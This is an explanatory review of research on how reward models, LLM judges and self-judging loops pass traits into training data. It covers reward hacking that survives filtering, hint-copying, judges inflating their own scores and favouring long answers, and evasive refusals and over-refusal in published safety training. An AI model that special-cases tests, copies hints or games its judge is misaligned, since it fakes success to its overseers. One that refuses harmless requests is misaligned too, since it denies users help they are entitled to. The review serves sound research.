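A filter that checks only part of an answer can also miss a plainly visible trait. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a LessWrong post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, describes an experiment on reward hacking, which means getting credit through a loophole instead of doing the task. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which counted as a hack.

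They first added a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if that required special exceptions, and the model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten attempts at each problem and chose one that was not a hack. A language model checked the results for hacks, and they also looked through many by hand and found two or three that the checker had missed. This left 146 honest solutions with their reasoning. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions without the system prompt.

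The fine-tuned model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, and nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the system prompt left in place. Training on the honest solutions with the system prompt kept reduced hacking.

The reasoning probably carries the trait. Half of the 146 solutions mention the test cases in their reasoning, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that one is wrong. In one solution to a problem about finding the smallest of three numbers, the reasoning includes a possible workaround for the incorrect test, but the final program is correct. The solution passed the filter because the filter checked the program.

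Subliminal learning alone should not pass a trait from one model to a different one. To test whether it explained the effect, ariana_azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often before the training. But every model hacked more when trained without the system prompt than when trained with it, so readable content must account for at least part of the effect.

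Several commenters on the post were less surprised than its authors, because training a model without a prompt on answers it wrote with the prompt is a known way to make it behave as if the prompt were always there. They thought the model had learned the instruction to pass the tests, and that filtering out the hacks removed only some of the evidence of that instruction. Another commenter objected to the comparison with training on hacks, because that training kept the system prompt and so may have taught the model to hack only when told to.

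Another objection was that the filter might have dropped the problems on which models naturally hack, leaving examples in which they talk about hacking without doing it. The authors replied that choosing from ten attempts had kept many of those problems in. They agreed that the experiment lacks an important comparison, a model trained on the programs without the reasoning. Until someone trains that model, the role of the reasoning remains a plausible inference.

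The hacking trait came from the system prompt, and the filter failed to remove all of it. The extra hacking doesn't meet the definition of import from the judge, because the judge rejected every hack it found and training on hacks without the system prompt produced even more hacking. A prompt can also limit when a trait appears. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models trained with one extra line in their prompts cheated almost every time the line was present and hardly ever when it was removed.

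### Right answers from wrong reasoning

STaR's answer check can also miss bad reasoning, even without a change of prompt, as the squirrel question showed. The formula for one round of selection shows how much gets through.

On a question with five options, sound reasoning might always lead to the right answer and unsound reasoning to a random one. If 60% of a model's attempts are unsound, 12% of all attempts are lucky guesses and 40% are sound, so unsound reasoning makes up 23% of the accepted data. On a hard question where 95% of attempts are unsound, it makes up 79%. Both shares are lower than before selection because unsound reasoning passes the answer check only a fifth as often as sound reasoning. Checking answers therefore reduces the share of unsound reasoning, even though the reasoning itself isn't checked. If the model learned to match the accepted data exactly, a second round would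 reduce the 23% to about 6%.

That changes if the unsound route passes the judge more often than honest work. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a small Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with a hint at the answer in the prompt. The model learned to copy the hint, and it failed when the researchers removed or replaced the hint. If a model copies in 10% of its attempts, and copied answers always pass while honest ones pass half the time, copying makes up 18% of the accepted data after one round and 47% after three. This does count as import, because the judge accepts copied answers at a higher rate.

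Bad reasoning could also increase when the model sees the correct answer before explaining it, as in part of STaR's procedure. The training data leaves out that the model had already seen the answer, just as the LessWrong experiment left out the system prompt.

### How much of this applies to ordinary training

The number lists are deliberately artificial, to rule out every obvious way a trait could pass through the data. Any trait that still gets through must do so in a hidden way. In ordinary text, a judge biased toward cats could pick the answers that mention cats, and this visible transfer would probably be far larger than the hidden kind. Hidden transfer matters more for developers who have already removed the visible trait and assume the remaining data is safe.

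How hidden such traits are also depends on who reads the data. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, a teacher model that favored the United Kingdom answered everyday requests. A rule-based filter and a language model removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country, but a student model trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Later work found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading those remaining answers.

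A pipeline would be most exposed to hidden transfer of bias if its judge shares a base model with the student and gives finely graded scores. A prompted judge from another company that marks answers from 1 to 10 meets neither condition. A model that judges its own answers meets the first, and so does a reward model built from the student's base model, as is common. Neither Magistrali et al. nor Kim and Choi tested a trained reward model. For plain fine-tuning on accepted answers, the only direct measurements are the three small figures for cats, lions and pandas. They come from at most 10,000 examples, and Feng and colleagues found that subliminal learning from a teacher's text grows with the number of unique examples.

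The results on reasoning apply more directly. Many developers filter long solutions by the final answer alone, even though the unwanted reasoning is visible in the text. Hacking fell when the system prompt was the same in generation and training, so ordinary filtering may do little such harm. The risk arises when developers generate answers under special instructions and then train without them. For example, a developer might tell a model to consider whether each medical question could be dangerous, discard all the refusals, and train on the helpful answers together with their reasoning. The model could still learn to start every medical question by looking for reasons to refuse, and might sometimes find one, though nobody has tested this for refusals.

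## Systems in which a model judges itself

Some developers have the model score its own answers instead of using an outside judge. This saves the cost of a second model or of human labels, and the model may get better at judging as it gets better at answering. But whatever leads a model to write a bad answer may also lead it to approve that answer.

### Why a model approves its own mistakes

Suppose a model gives twice the real daily limit for a medicine in 30% of its answers and tends to make the same mistake when judging. A well-informed outside judge might accept 20% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones, which would reduce wrong answers to 10% of the training set. If the model judged its own answers, it might accept 80% of the wrong ones and 60% of the right ones, which would raise the wrong share to 36%. The covariance between acceptance and the mistake is −0.126 with the outside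 judge and +0.042 with the model as judge. If the model gave the wrong limit every time, the outside judge could reject every answer and so drop the question from the training set, but a model judging itself would still train on its mistake.

Style can work the same way. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), judges tend to give higher scores to text that resembles what they would write, in effect treating probability as quality. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) formalizes self-judging by scoring each answer as the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If an answer's chance of selection is proportional to e^score, as in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, each round squares the answers' probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are one stock refusal and the other 80% are spread evenly over 1,000 different direct answers. After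 one round, the refusal makes up 98% of the answers, only because the model always words it the same way. This is an extreme case, because a judge that reads an answer and states a verdict follows its own probabilities much more loosely.

Updating the judge also makes the model concentrate faster on the answers it already finds most likely. Three rounds raise each original probability to the eighth power if the model's scores change as it learns, compared with the fourth power if the scores are fixed at the start.

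When a model is trained on answers it has judged itself, a general bias toward its own text would do little harm, because every candidate gets the same bonus. The harm comes from scoring some of its answers higher than others for reasons unrelated to quality.

A different model makes a better judge only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models that shared a developer or base architecture, and also for pairs of accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper and faster kind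 of judge, though unstated habits of the human raters could explain some of this repetition. The same overlap limits how much a panel of judges can help (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026).

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of a self-judging loop. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a now outdated model, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5, three times. The researchers used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, then repeated the process with the new model. They count three iterations, but the first is the supervised fine-tuning, so only two rounds used the model's own scores.

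| | Before self-judging | After one round | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The answers became 42% longer in one round and 64% longer in the next. Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed to the higher win rate, because GPT-4 judged the comparisons and length is known to correlate with higher scores. They also leave open whether the model was exploiting its own judge. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models, which suggests a real improvement, although people can favour longer answers too.

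The model's grading instructions may have encouraged length and a particular style, because an answer earned its fourth point for being comprehensive and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective. Yuan et al. also used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare saved versions of the model when deciding when to stop each training run. Any bias towards longer answers in Claude 2 could have favoured the wordier versions.

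Yuan and colleagues also tried something close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They took 11,254 answers that the model had scored 5 out of 5, added them to the supervised data, and trained on the combined set without any rejected answers. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the supervised baseline and lost 30%. They found no settings in which this approach helped.

Filtering alone would probably also lengthen answers more slowly than DPO did. Suppose the lengths of a model's answers to one prompt are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. Even if the judge always picked the longest of four answers, its picks would be only about 31% longer than average, which is less than the growth in either round. DPO also pushes the model away from the low-scoring answers, so the model can go beyond anything in its training data.

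### When the judge learns from its own verdicts

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote answers, scored them, and then compared pairs of its own verdicts to decide which was more accurate. The researchers used DPO to train it on both the answers and the verdicts. They ran four iterations, with seven answers per prompt and eleven verdicts per answer.

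They expected answers to grow longer, so they changed the selection rule. Answers with scores close to the highest count as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the preferred answer. The dispreferred answer is the longest of those near the bottom. A parameter ρ sets how close is close enough:

top band = from (1 − ρ) × highest + ρ × lowest, up to highest

For example, if scores range from 3 to 5 and ρ = 0.4, any answer scoring at least 4.2 is in the top band. Setting ρ to zero turns the rule off.

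Answers averaged 2,064 characters after the third iteration. A fourth iteration raised the average to 2,212 without the rule and to 2,127 with ρ = 0.3, but lowered it to 2,003 with ρ = 0.4. The nearly constant length across the published iterations therefore reflects a well-chosen ρ, and doesn't show that the judge had stopped favouring long answers.

The researchers also ran the original self-rewarding method on the same model. In the fourth iteration, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 36.1% with the rule off and 32.0% at ρ = 0.3. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates were 34.7% with the rule off and 35.8% at ρ = 0.3. Some of the apparent improvement in an uncorrected win rate therefore comes from the evaluator's preference for longer answers.

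The judge also became more lenient. When the model compared two of its own verdicts, it chose the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first iteration and 98% in the second. Training on these choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. All of these scores were for answers by the original Llama model, so better answers can't explain the increase.

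Leniency matters more in a loop with a fixed threshold than in one that keeps the best of several answers, where it matters only if it makes scores harder to tell apart. If the developers had accepted every answer scoring at least 4.5, the filter would have removed fewer and fewer answers. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two iterations. They report that its drift toward high scores and its growing preference for whichever verdict came first limited further progress.

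In their one trial of an outside judge, the researchers had Starling-RM-34B, a reward model, choose the answers for the first iteration. The length-corrected win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for self-judging. The researchers suspect that Starling's own length bias caused the lower result.

### Self-preference without training

A model may score its own answers highly because it is biased or because the answers are good. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two explanations by subtracting an answer's measured quality from the score the model gave it. The paper studies self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer without any change to its weights. The process keeps a rewrite only if the model scores it higher than the previous version.

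GPT-4 and Gemini each rewrote translations from Yoruba ten times. GPT-4's overestimate of its own work rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points on a 25-point scale, and Gemini's rose from 9.6 to 17.6. A human rater found no measurable improvement in the translations. In a separate test, three open models used their own scores to pick the best of several candidate translations. Llama 2's overestimate rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

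Xu and colleagues call this the amplification of self-bias. But the winner's curse would produce much the same pattern with any noisy judge, even one with no preference for its own work. It doesn't explain the overestimates before any selection, which could reflect self-preference or a general leniency toward translations from a language the models read poorly.

Another of their tests is better evidence. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase translations that a separate system had produced. Paraphrasing made the translations worse, yet each model overrated them more after rewriting them in its own style. But each model scored only its own paraphrases, so another judge might also have overrated the smoother wording.

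Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use three other models to estimate the true quality of answers. Their measure, the DBG score, is the win rate a model gives its own answers minus the win rate the three models give them. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a 52.3% win rate against a Llama model of similar size, and the three models gave it 54.5%, so its preference for its own answers was not favouritism by this measure. Among the Qwen models, the score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

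Much of the measured bias in small models may come from random guessing. If a weak model deserves to win 10% of the time but picks winners at random, it gives itself a 50% win rate, for a DBG score of 40 points. *Beyond the Surface* contains a sign of this. Rewriting all answers in one style cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the paper treats this as a reduction in bias. But the win rate Llama gave itself hardly changed, from 49.5% to 49.8%. The score fell because the outside judges (only two in this test, since the third had done the rewriting) found the answers closer in quality.

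In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested directly for guesswork. They took contests in which a judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model. A judge that favours its own work should vote for its own bad answer more often than for the substitute. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the substitution, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance.

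The smallest Qwen model gave its own inferior answers a 49.8% chance of winning on the data from *Beyond the Surface*, but essentially none of that was self-preference. The 32-billion-parameter version gave its own inferior answers only a 22.3% chance, but 11.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction. The larger model was therefore the better judge, but had more real self-preference.

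In a training loop, a judge that guesses lets mistakes through without making them more common. A confident judge can do more harm, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions with checkable answers. When exactly one of two solutions to a mathematics problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still chose that solution 86% of the time, too often to be explained by random guessing. The model may favor the same faulty reasoning whoever wrote it, as with the mistaken medicine limit. Having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the problem.

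### Judges and their relatives' students

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own output. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Gemini 1.5, then had GPT-4o and Gemini each compare the two models' answers. Both judges saw the same answers, so a difference between their verdicts can't come from a difference in answer quality.

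The leakage score is how far a student's win rate from its related judge exceeds its average win rate from both judges, as a percentage of that average. Averaged over the two students, it was 23.6%. If the students were equally good, each judge would have given its related student about 62% of the wins. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were more distant members of the same families.

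A judge did not always favour a student related to it. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two teachers and judges, the favouritism score was −0.1%, possibly because the two models have similar preferences. The judges recognised their students' answers no better than chance. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the favouritism seems to be a response to familiar style.

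One of the smaller results is the most relevant to judge-approved training. In the main experiment, the students learned from text that GPT-4o or Gemini had written. In another, the two models only chose between pairs of existing answers, and the students were trained on those choices with DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to DPO, which they expect to cause less memorisation than fine-tuning, but the students also had much less of the judge's style to copy. Training on a judge's choices still moved the students slightly toward that judge's preferences, beyond any gain in quality that the other judge also recognised.

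### SERL

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied self-judging to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, using reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The model writes four answers to each prompt and compares them in pairs, and each answer's reward is its share of wins. The model also earns a reward as judge when a verdict agrees with the overall ranking that its verdicts produce. This second reward encourages consistency but doesn't ensure accuracy, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

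Ou and colleagues controlled for position and length biases. They swapped the order of the answers in half of the comparisons, because otherwise the judge came to favour whichever answer it saw second. To control for length, they counted only comparisons between answers within about 20% of each other's length and gave shorter winners a larger reward. Average summaries stayed at around 600 tokens with length control, but passed 1,000 within a few iterations without it.

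They also reran three other self-judging methods on the same model, leaving out the initial supervised training. The table gives the change in average length from the untrained Qwen3-8B, calculated from their figures.

| Method | Summaries | Stories | General questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SERL | +12% | +21% | −3% |
| Self-Rewarding | −14% | +38% | −1% |
| Meta-Rewarding | +35% | +60% | −1% |
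| Online DPO, self-judged | +69% | +29% | +11% |

Answers often grow longer, but not always. On general questions, most methods barely changed answer length, perhaps because the starting model's answers were already long. SERL's length-corrected win rate on those questions still rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, so self-judging can improve a model without making it wordier. GPT-4o evaluated the summaries and stories, and Ou et al. report no measure of how varied the answers remained.

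### What made the answers longer

The runs with and without length control are the best evidence that selection affects length. Each comparison used the same model and training method and changed only the treatment of length. But the length rules favour short answers, so the comparisons show that developers can change length by changing what they reward. They don't show how much longer answers become when a model trains on the judge's picks instead of random ones.

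Without that control, the growth in answer length in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* has several possible explanations. The judge may have overrated length, or the longer answers may have been better, especially if the starting model's answers were too short. The training itself may also have contributed, since Guo and colleagues found that even unfiltered self-training can strengthen a model's habits. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a model whose coding accuracy rose and then collapsed during reinforcement learning, even though the reward was a reliable pass-or-fail check.

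A control run that paired answers from the same pools at random for DPO could settle much of this. If answers lengthened less in that run, people or an unrelated judge could compare long and short answers from the original pools to see whether the extra length improved them. The same experiment could measure evasive refusals, but Yuan and colleagues did no safety evaluation and left it to later work.

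## Evasive refusals in published safety training

The self-judging experiments measured length and win rates but not refusals. Laboratories that train models for safety have written about refusals more often, and they sometimes name the judge as the probable cause. Their reports describe two faults. A model may refuse a harmful request with a stock phrase instead of explaining its objection, or it may refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. A judge can encourage one fault without the other, so it matters which one a report measured.

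### Raters who preferred "I can't answer that"

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic trained in early 2022, using PPO against a reward model fitted to crowdworkers' comparisons. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful of two answers. Others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the researchers treated as the worse one.

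Many of the early models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores well on any provocative prompt, and a model only has to recognise such prompts to use it. Consistent with this explanation, the trained model scored near the top of the range in the reward model's training data on provocative prompts, while its scores on ordinary requests were unremarkable.

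The researchers would have preferred a model that could talk a user out of a harmful plan, which they call "hostage negotiation". But the workers always continued the conversation with the more harmful answer, so after the first turn the data contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. As a result, the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what a good refusal looks like.

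A further experiment measured the judge's bias directly. Reward models trained only on harmlessness comparisons tended to prefer the less helpful answer to an ordinary request, picking the more helpful one much less often than chance. Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons largely solved this, especially for large reward models. Giving harmlessness ten times its normal weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

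Anthropic partly fixed the exaggerated responses by including more ordinary requests in the reinforcement-learning prompts. This suggests that the mix of prompts contributed to the problem along with the judge. Bai and colleagues don't report refusal rates from before and after the change, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the assistant had often refused to discuss controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. It attributes this ultimately to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. Their instructions had concerned only how harmful an answer was, and few answers are less harmful than a stock refusal.

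For new comparison tests, Anthropic told workers to choose the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. A small change like this can reverse which kind of answer selection favors. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to harmful requests are stock refusals and the rest are equally harmless explanations. If raters prefer the refusal in 60% of pairs that contain one of each, best-of-2 selection raises the share of refusals to 34%. If the new instruction lowers that 60% to 20%, the share falls to 17%.

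Under the new instructions, workers gave the older kind of assistant worse harmlessness ratings late in its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the assistant was becoming more evasive and that the workers now penalised evasiveness. A separate model that predicted how harmful a conversation was, from 0 to 4, supports their explanation, because its scores showed the assistant still becoming less harmful. But Anthropic had also switched to workers from a different company, who may have had different preferences. The new instructions applied only to the tests, and the reward model for the older kind of assistant still learned from the old comparisons, so nobody tested whether better instructions would have produced a less evasive model.

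Anthropic instead replaced the human harmlessness judges with a language model. The procedure, called Constitutional AI, has two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt. It then criticises and rewrites its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewrites, together with helpful answers to ordinary requests.
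2. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the less harmful one according to one of the principles. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these choices and from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and then guides reinforcement learning.

The first stage resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning, except that the model repairs its answers and keeps them all.

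Bai and colleagues report that the final model was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections. This may be due to the new judge, the first stage of training, or both. The first-stage rewrites were rarely evasive, so the second stage began with few evasive answers for any judge to reward. The older assistant had started from a pretrained model without that first stage. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would have had to train the first-stage model with the old, human-trained judge.

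Models trained for too long against the new judge became overly harsh, or added stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers to most provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Stock comfort had replaced evasive refusals as a style marker, and no developer would have asked for it.

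Anthropic made several changes that seemed to help, though it judged them only by reading answers. It rewrote principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated replies. It also softened the labels in a version where the judge reasoned before choosing, because that judge was almost always nearly certain of its choice. The reward model converts the gap between two answers' scores into a probability of preference:

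P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

To match a label that gives response A a 99% chance of being better than response B, the preference model has to score A about 4.6 higher. Anthropic capped the labels at 60%, which requires a gap of only 0.41. A phrase that the judge confidently prefers then raises the score much less. This probably helps reinforcement learning more than best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores.

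### Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is a more direct case because Meta trained the chat model by rejection sampling alone until its fourth version. Meta used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For the safety model, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and then picked the safest of several replies, following written guidelines.

Meta also trained the safety model on Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons, so the model could have picked up a preference for evasion from Anthropic's crowdworkers. Meta doesn't report testing for this. It found that adding 10% helpfulness data made the safety model more accurate on pairs in which both answers were safe, which would include an evasive refusal paired with a safe, useful answer. Even so, the safety model matched people's helpfulness rankings only 56.2% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the helpfulness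 model.

When Meta later added PPO, it combined the two judges with a simple rule:

- if the prompt is tagged as potentially unsafe, or the answer's safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score;
- otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

On a tagged prompt, the helpfulness score is ignored. If the paracetamol question were tagged, a suggestion to ask a pharmacist, scored 0.95 for safety, would beat a correct dose scored 0.90, however useful the dose was. The newsletter Interconnects also criticised the rule because the two judges can disagree strongly about an answer. The threshold of 0.15 was less of a problem, since only about one in nine of the answers below it on Meta's safety test set were safe. However, it missed 45% of the unsafe answers.

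To measure how safety data affected refusals, Meta then trained six versions of the model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus varying amounts of safety data, from none to all of roughly 100,000 examples. More safety data raised the average safety score and left the average helpfulness score unchanged. But Meta also ran a refusal classifier on the answers and found that models trained with more safety data refused more legitimate requests.

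When trained on all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. One refusal in 2,000 ordinary prompts would barely change an average helpfulness score, so the problem did not show up in the judge's scores.

This experiment is more informative than most published accounts because it changed one factor, the amount of safety data, and then counted refusals. An increase in false refusals can therefore come from the data mix, without any change of judge. Some caution was also deliberate. Meta's guidelines treated "unqualified advice" on medical, financial and legal matters as a risk category, so annotators may have rated a cautious answer about a medicine highly because Meta had asked them to.

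In one part of the training, Meta used the judge, a safety reward model, to limit caution. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a prompt, sampled an answer, and fine-tuned the model on the prompt and answer without the instruction. Doing this with harmless prompts led to more false refusals, so Meta used only adversarial ones. Even then, the instruction could make good answers vague and full of generic concerns, so Meta kept the new answer only if the reward model scored it higher than the original.

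The instruction greatly raised the scores of poor answers but often lowered those of good ones. Part of that pattern would appear with any second sample, because an unusually high score tends to be followed by a more average one. Still, the safety judge sometimes ranked a vague answer below a specific one, so it does not simply reward caution.

### Refusals graded against written rules

In 2024, OpenAI introduced rule-based rewards, in which a language model checks specific statements about an answer, such as whether it refuses, apologises briefly or lectures the user. The request determines which statements count in the answer's favour, so a refusal that raises the reward on a dangerous request lowers it on a harmless one. OpenAI added this reward to the score from a helpfulness reward model and trained with PPO. It reported a better balance of safety and usefulness than training on human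 safety ratings, which can make a model overly cautious if the raters' instructions are imprecise.

OpenAI wanted refusals of clearly disallowed requests to include a brief apology, so an increase in apologies after such training would be an intended effect of the judge. The same increase would be a bias if it came from the judges in the apology audit, because they were supposed to assess safety alone.

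### How deliberative alignment filters the model's own answers

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) goes further and teaches the rules to the model itself. OpenAI used the method on its o-series models, which reason before they answer. The first part is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a safety judge:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It collects prompts labelled by safety category and puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
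3. A reward model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI filters them by score.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, including the reasoning. The model has to learn what the policy contains, because it no longer sees the text.
5. Reinforcement learning continues the training, with the same reward model supplying a reward.

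People write the policy, but they don't write or label any answers.

In an example from OpenAI, a user asks, in a simple code, how to take untraceable payments for a pornography site so that the police can't find them. The o1 model decodes the request, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and replies "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." By Anthropic's 2022 standard this is an evasive answer, since it gives the user no explanation. But OpenAI notes that the reply follows its style guidelines for hard refusals, so if the judge rewarded it, the reward matched what OpenAI wanted.

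OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, on two tests. StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests, which the researchers combined with known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. XSTest pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar structure to catch models that react to alarming words. The o1 model resisted the harmful requests better than the others and also did well at answering the harmless ones. OpenAI describes the result as an improvement on both kinds of error at once.

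A model trained on its own answers, selected by a safety judge, can give fewer unnecessary refusals than earlier models did. This is the main counterexample to the idea that filtering for safety must make a model evasive.

### What the result leaves open about the filter

To tell whether the filter imported any refusals, we need to compare the finished model with the model from step 1, which had no safety training and presumably refused very little, rather than with other companies' models. Suppose the step 1 model refused 0.5% of harmless prompts, the finished model refused 4%, and a rival refused 8%. The finished model would be better calibrated than the rival, but it would still refuse eight times as often as the step 1 model.

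A rise in evasive refusals could also come from the policy in the system prompt rather than from the judge. The policy changes what the model writes before the judge sees anything, and fine-tuning with the policy removed then makes that behaviour persist without it. The control would be the same model fine-tuned on an equal number of randomly chosen answers, all written with the policy in the prompt. The full paper describes tests of the separate training stages, from which OpenAI concluded that fine-tuning gives the model a strong starting tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning refines it. Those tests don't separate the effect of the policy prompt from the effect of the judge's filtering.

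There is good reason to expect the effect to be small, or even helpful. OpenAI's judge has a written policy on when to answer and when to refuse, so it can mark down refusals that the policy doesn't support. If it accepts 60% of refusals of harmless requests and 90% of direct answers to them, one round of training on the accepted responses reduces the odds of a refusal by a third.

Starting from a helpful-only model also protects against a judge biased toward refusals, because the model produces few refusals to select. Liu and colleagues found that judges accepted usage policies that a model had invented. Giving the judge the real policy may prevent this, since the judge could check whether a cited rule exists. OpenAI does not report testing whether it does, and a model could still learn to misapply a real rule.

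The training teaches the model to look for a relevant rule when a request seems sensitive, which might lead it to find reasons to refuse where there are none. The XSTest results suggest that this wasn't a common problem in o1. An outside study, *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), reports one case in which o1 refused a benign request even though the user had explained that it was for safety research. The interface displayed no reasoning before the refusal, and the researchers suggest that with more reasoning the model could have given a safe and helpful answer. But one case can't establish that too little reasoning caused the refusal, and the model may have reasoned without the interface displaying it.

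The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, accepts that the method works well for following a content policy. But he worries that a mistake in the initial setup could become entrenched and spread, because the developers use a model to judge model outputs during training, without human feedback. This extends the concern about amplification in earlier sections from style to goals. OpenAI checks the finished model against human evaluations, which should catch an obvious rise in refusals but would be less likely to catch an error that the evaluators share with the people who wrote the policy. The pipeline OpenAI describes filters once and then moves to reinforcement learning, so we can't infer much from its results about the effects of many rounds of filtering.

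*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) introduces a more recent method, CADA, in which a model generates varied safety cases and is trained with reinforcement learning on its own reasoning about them. Unlike deliberative alignment, CADA doesn't filter the data against a fixed set of safety specifications. It improved safety on three sets of harmful requests, including StrongREJECT, and reduced over-refusal on XSTest.

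CADA also changes the training examples by adding concrete cases to general rules, and the researchers credit the variety of cases, so the result doesn't establish that the specification filter had been causing refusals. A cleaner test would keep the cases and the reinforcement learning the same and vary only whether a judge filters the data.

### Safe completions

Deliberative alignment still trained o1 and its successor o3 to decide whether to answer or refuse. In 2025, OpenAI changed the training goal for GPT-5 to *safe completions*, which are answers that give as much help as the safety policy allows, even when a full answer would be too dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes this training.

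The older approach, refusal training, focuses on the user's apparent intent, so its decisions depend heavily on how a request is worded. OpenAI gives an example of two prompts for the same information about setting off an electric match, a small igniter used in fireworks. o3 flatly refused the one with a terse list requesting the current, battery and circuit resistance. The approach is especially awkward in biology and computer security, where a general explanation may be harmless but a detailed protocol dangerous.

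Judging the answer instead of the request changes which answer is chosen. Suppose a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on safety and on helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores.

| Answer to a sensitive technical question | Safety | Helpfulness | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare refusal | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| General explanation without dangerous detail | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Full instructions | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

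With these invented scores, a judge that scores only safety picks the refusal, one that scores only helpfulness picks the full instructions, and the combined judge picks the general explanation. People liked this kind of explanation in the study by Zheng and colleagues, but several reward models scored it lowest, so developers couldn't get the same result by adding an ordinary reward model.

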